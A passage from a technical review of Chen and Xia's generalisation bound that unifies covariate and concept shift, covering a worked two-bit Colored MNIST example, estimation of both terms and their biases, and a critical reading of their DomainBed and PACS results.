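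1. Pair source and target inputs according to γ\*, and then pair their labels so that they differ as little as possible on average.
2. Within each pair, the target loss exceeds the source loss by at most L times the distance between the labels plus L_h · L′ times the distance between the inputs.
3. On average, the distance between the labels is S_cpt. The distance between the inputs is at most S_cov, because the penalty only adds to it.

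The bound allows noisy labels, many classes and regression, and it has no λ. According to Chen and Xia, several earlier bounds also used optimal transport for the inputs but kept λ. The new bound requires a model whose output changes gradually, because a rule that jumps from 0 to 1 on continuous inputs has no finite L_h.

To work out the case of two-bit digits with noisy labels, let the distance between two images be the number of bits in which they differ. Then L_h is 1 for both rules. Also let β be close to zero.

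| Features and rule | Source error | S_cov | S_cpt | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits, predict the colour | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.58 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| Both bits, predict the shape | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.58 | 1.21 | 0.25 |
| Colour alone | 0.15 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shape alone | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the model receives both bits, the bound is slightly tighter than that of Zhao and colleagues, which gives 1.17 and 1.27, but it still exceeds 1 and ranks the rules in the wrong order. With a single bit it is exact, as theirs is. It also accounts for the harmful map of the two intervals. After that map, the two feature distributions coincide, the plan pairs each point with itself when β is small, and S_cpt rises to 1, which equals the target error.

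The new term works less well with clean labels. S_cpt is 0.375, even though covariate shift holds exactly and the labelling disagreement is zero. The share of images whose colour matches their shape is 75 percentage points higher in the source than in the target, so the transport plan has to turn this excess into images where the two differ. Changing the colour has the same transport cost as changing the shape, so half of the excess changes shape and therefore label. The bound for the colour rule becomes 0.15 + 0.75 + 0.375 ≈ 1.28, whereas the 2010 bound gives the exact value of 0.90.

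Chen and Xia prove that S_cpt equals the older term when the labels are noise-free, the input distributions are identical and β is zero. When the inputs differ, S_cpt can count a change of inputs as a change of labelling. A distance that gave changes of colour less weight than changes of shape would remove the problem in this example, but only someone who knows which feature is spurious could choose it.

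In their own comparison, on simulated data with ten input dimensions, the new bound became tighter than that of Zhao and colleagues as either kind of shift grew. To calculate the older bound, they had to use the true labelling functions, which are known only in a simulation.

### Estimating the two terms

The transport cost between a source sample and a target sample greatly overestimates S_cov in high dimensions, because even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. The excess shrinks only as N^(−1/d) for N examples and d dimensions. With the 128 features that Chen and Xia use for Colored MNIST, a thousand times more data would reduce the excess by about 5%.

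They therefore split each sample into halves, S₁ and S₂ for the source and T₁ and T₂ for the target, and subtract the distance that arises from sampling alone. With W for the transport cost,

estimate² = | ½W(S₁,T₁)² + ½W(S₂,T₂)² − ½W(S₁,S₂)² − ½W(T₁,T₂)² |

In simulations with 70 dimensions, this estimate stayed close to the true distance. The estimate of S_cpt is the average distance between the labels of examples paired by the best plan between the two full samples.

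Chen and Xia prove that both estimates converge as the sample size grows. The result for S_cov holds for β = 0, and the one for S_cpt for β > 0. The main experiments use β = 0.2, which the S_cov result does not cover. The estimate of S_cov can also be too low, so the estimated bound is not a guaranteed upper limit.

Noisy labels bias the estimate of S_cpt in the other direction. They can make it overstate S_cpt because it compares single labels, and two noisy labels can differ even when their probabilities are equal. Chen and Xia prove that the overstatement is at most √I_S + √I_T, where I_S and I_T are the squared errors that remain in each distribution even with the best possible prediction. For the two-bit digits, I_S is 0.109 and I_T is 0.080, so the overstatement could be as large as 0.61. When the features contain both bits, the actual overstatement is only about 0.03.

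The overestimate is larger for shape, the feature one would like a model to use. With shape alone, a 7 has label 1 with probability 0.75 in both source and target, so the true conditional shift is zero. But two labels drawn at random for 7s differ in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of pairs, so the estimate is 0.375. This raises the estimated bound for shape alone from 0.25 to 0.63. For colour alone, the estimated bound is 0.93 instead of 0.90, so the two features are still in the right order.

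In a simulated regression task with a true conditional shift of 1, the bias was 0.14 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.49 when the standard deviation was 1. With a standard deviation of 10, the bias was about 10 times the true shift.

A more basic limitation is that estimating S_cpt requires labelled examples from the target, the same circularity that Ben-David and colleagues admitted for λ. Chen and Xia ended the earlier version of the paper, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), by promising "accurate pre-deployment error prediction", but the conclusion of the 2026 version omits this promise. The method can help explain a failure after it happens, much like the split into changes of X and of Y|X that Liu and colleagues applied to census records.

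Chen and Xia tested the bound on data from a competition to predict the heat stability of enzymes, a task that thousands of participants had struggled with. They trained a small network on 60 enzyme families and estimated the bound for each of 120 others. The bounds were close to the measured errors. Most of the difficulty came from the conditional shift, which a method that only matched the inputs would not have addressed.

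### Measured bounds on Colored MNIST and PACS

For the two DomainBed datasets, Chen and Xia measured the shifts in a network's learned features, so h is only the network's last layer. They compared ordinary training, CORAL and MMD matching. They followed DomainBed's procedure, with 20 random settings per method and training-domain validation, and apparently held out each environment in turn. They used the pooled training environments as the source and calculated the bound every 100 training steps on Colored MNIST and every 20 on PACS.

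On Colored MNIST, the bound followed the test error well. On PACS, where the representation has 2,048 features, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the test error within each run.

Some of this agreement is expected, because the bound contains the source error, which changes during training along with the test error. On Colored MNIST, the three held-out environments also differ greatly in difficulty, so a term measured with target labels will separate the reversed environment from the other two even if it does not reflect differences within each environment.

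For ordinary training tested on the reversed environment, the estimate of S_cpt was between 1.45 and 1.49, depending on β. Values above 1 are possible if two different labels are counted as 2 apart, as they are under a common way of coding classes. If so, the estimate corresponds to about 0.72 to 0.74 on the scale used here. The two-bit calculation gives 0.78 for colour alone and 0.61 for both bits, so the features the network learned seem to have behaved much like colour alone.

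### Did matching help on Colored MNIST?

Chen and Xia also report that CORAL and MMD matching had smaller bounds than ordinary training on Colored MNIST, and "consequently lower error". This is hard to reconcile with the two-bit calculation, in which matching cannot distinguish colour from shape and training then favours colour because it gives lower source error. Matching also has almost no difference to remove, since the inputs of the two training environments differ only in how often colour and shape match (65% of images in one and 70% in the other).

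DomainBed's own results do not show such a benefit either. With the same rule for choosing models, accuracy on the reversed environment was 10.0% for ordinary training, 10.1% for CORAL and 10.5% for MMD matching. On the other two environments, the three methods' accuracies were within about a percentage point of each other.

The measure of error may explain the discrepancy. DomainBed counts wrong answers, whereas Chen and Xia use the absolute difference between label and output, which also depends on confidence. Suppose a model relies on colour alone but assigns a probability of only 0.6 to the label that the colour suggests. On the reversed environment its average absolute error is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.58, compared with 0.90 for a fully confident colour model, although both models misclassify 90% of the images. Smaller weights in the last layer also lower L_h and therefore the bound.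 So if matching makes the network less confident, it can reduce both the bound and the measured error without changing which feature the network uses. Chen and Xia also plot checkpoints from throughout training, including early ones at which a network may not yet have learned to use colour.

The results with test-domain validation support the same conclusion. Even when labels from the reversed environment were used to select models, CORAL did no better than ordinary training in either DomainBed or the study by Ye and colleagues. MMD matching reached 50.2% in DomainBed and 50.7% in the Ye study, about what a model would score by giving every digit the same label.
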